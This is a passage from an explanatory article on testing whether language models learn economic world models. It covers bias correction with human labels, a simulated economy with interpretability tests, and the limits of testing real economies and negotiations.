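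For forecasts, the precaution is to rule out memorised answers, which made GPT-4o look so good at forecasting past American growth. Ludwig and colleagues found the same risk with bills from the US Congress: GPT-4o completed 344 of 10,000 descriptions word for word from their first halves. For measurements, such as the share of news articles that are pessimistic about the economy, it is to have people label a small random sample and use their labels to correct the model's. In the simplest case, the corrected average is

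$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} \hat{V}_r + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{checked}} (V_r - \hat{V}_r)$$

where *V̂* is the model's label for article *r*, *V* is the human label, *N* is the number of articles and *n* is the number that people checked. If the model calls 40 per cent of all articles pessimistic, but its rate in the checked sample is 7 points higher than the human one, the corrected figure is 33 per cent.

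Ludwig and colleagues are pessimistic about world models partly because of the studies of taxi routes and orbits, which Mullainathan and Rambachan co-wrote. Neither study trained its main networks on general text, and the claim that advanced reasoning models fail in the same way seems to rest on the small test with five solar systems. The practical advice is still sound, because the correction works even if a model has a good world model.

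However, neither precaution covers a policy that no government has tried, because there are no outcomes to test against and no texts for people to label. Liang points to the same difficulty in using language models to simulate human behaviour. An economic theory's predictions have to follow from its assumptions, but nothing guarantees that a language model's answers in a new situation will be consistent with its earlier ones. Liang allows that training may have produced an internal structure that enforces this consistency, but wants evidence of it before trusting the answers.

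### An illustration with a simulated economy

Researchers could look for such evidence in an economy whose equations they wrote themselves. The following example is invented to show how the tests would carry over:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.8\,x_t - 0.5\,(i_t - \pi_t) + u_t \qquad\qquad \pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + 0.2\,x_t$$

Here *x* is demand pressure, meaning how far spending exceeds what the economy can comfortably produce. Inflation is π, the central bank's interest rate is *i*, and *u* is a random shock. Suppose the bank always sets its rate at 1.5π + 0.5*x*. Substituting this into the first equation gives

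$$x_{t+1} = 0.55\,x_t - 0.25\,\pi_t + u_t$$

A network could learn this shortcut and predict as well as someone who knew the full equations, without representing what interest rates do. For example, if *x* is 2 and inflation is 3 per cent this quarter, the bank sets its rate at 5.5 per cent. Without a shock, both the shortcut and the true equation give an *x* of 0.35 next quarter. If the bank instead holds its rate at 2 per cent, the true equation gives 2.1, but the shortcut still gives 0.35.

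If the bank never departed from its rule, no learner could work out the effect of interest rates from the data. The simulation would therefore need to run under several policies, with one kept out of training. A program would turn each run into news reports about prices, interest rates, job vacancies and busy restaurants, without ever stating *x*. After training a network on these reports, the researchers could test it in four ways:

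- **Probing:** They fit a linear probe for *x* and compare it with a probe that uses only word counts.
- **Comparing histories:** They find different histories that end with the same *x*, inflation and policy, and check that the network's forecasts match. Histories that end in different states should produce different forecasts.
- **Intervening:** They raise *x* by 1 in the hidden state. Predicted inflation for the next quarter should rise by 0.2 points. Next quarter's *x* should rise by 0.8 if the reports say that the bank will leave its rate alone, but by only 0.55 if it follows its usual rule.
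- **Changing the policy:** They describe the policy left out of training and check whether the forecasts follow the original equations.

A network that passed all four would show that training on text can teach at least a very simple economic mechanism, but not that GPT-6 Astra or any other existing model has learned how a real economy works. Researchers could put the same reports about an invented country in an existing model's prompt, but the model might then succeed by reasoning about the reports rather than by using a mechanism it learned in training.

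### Why real economies, wars and negotiations are harder to test

The measures used on the taxi networks require pairs of histories that lead to exactly the same state. No two real economies are in the same state, and economists could not confirm it if they were. The measures also require a list of everything that could happen next, but historians can observe only what did happen. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only worlds with known, finite states. The inductive-bias probe can handle continuous quantities such as a planet's position, but the tester still has to specify the state and compute it correctly for every example.

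Secrecy is a further problem with wars and negotiations. Decades later, archives may reveal some of what was hidden, but they can't show how a cancelled offensive would have gone.

Negotiation allows a partial test because experimenters can set the worst deal each side may accept. They could tell one participant not to sell below $700 and another not to pay more than $900, record the conversation, and fit a probe for both limits to a language model's activations as it reads the transcript. The experimenters would know the limits exactly, but they still wouldn't have equations for how each person will respond to an offer.
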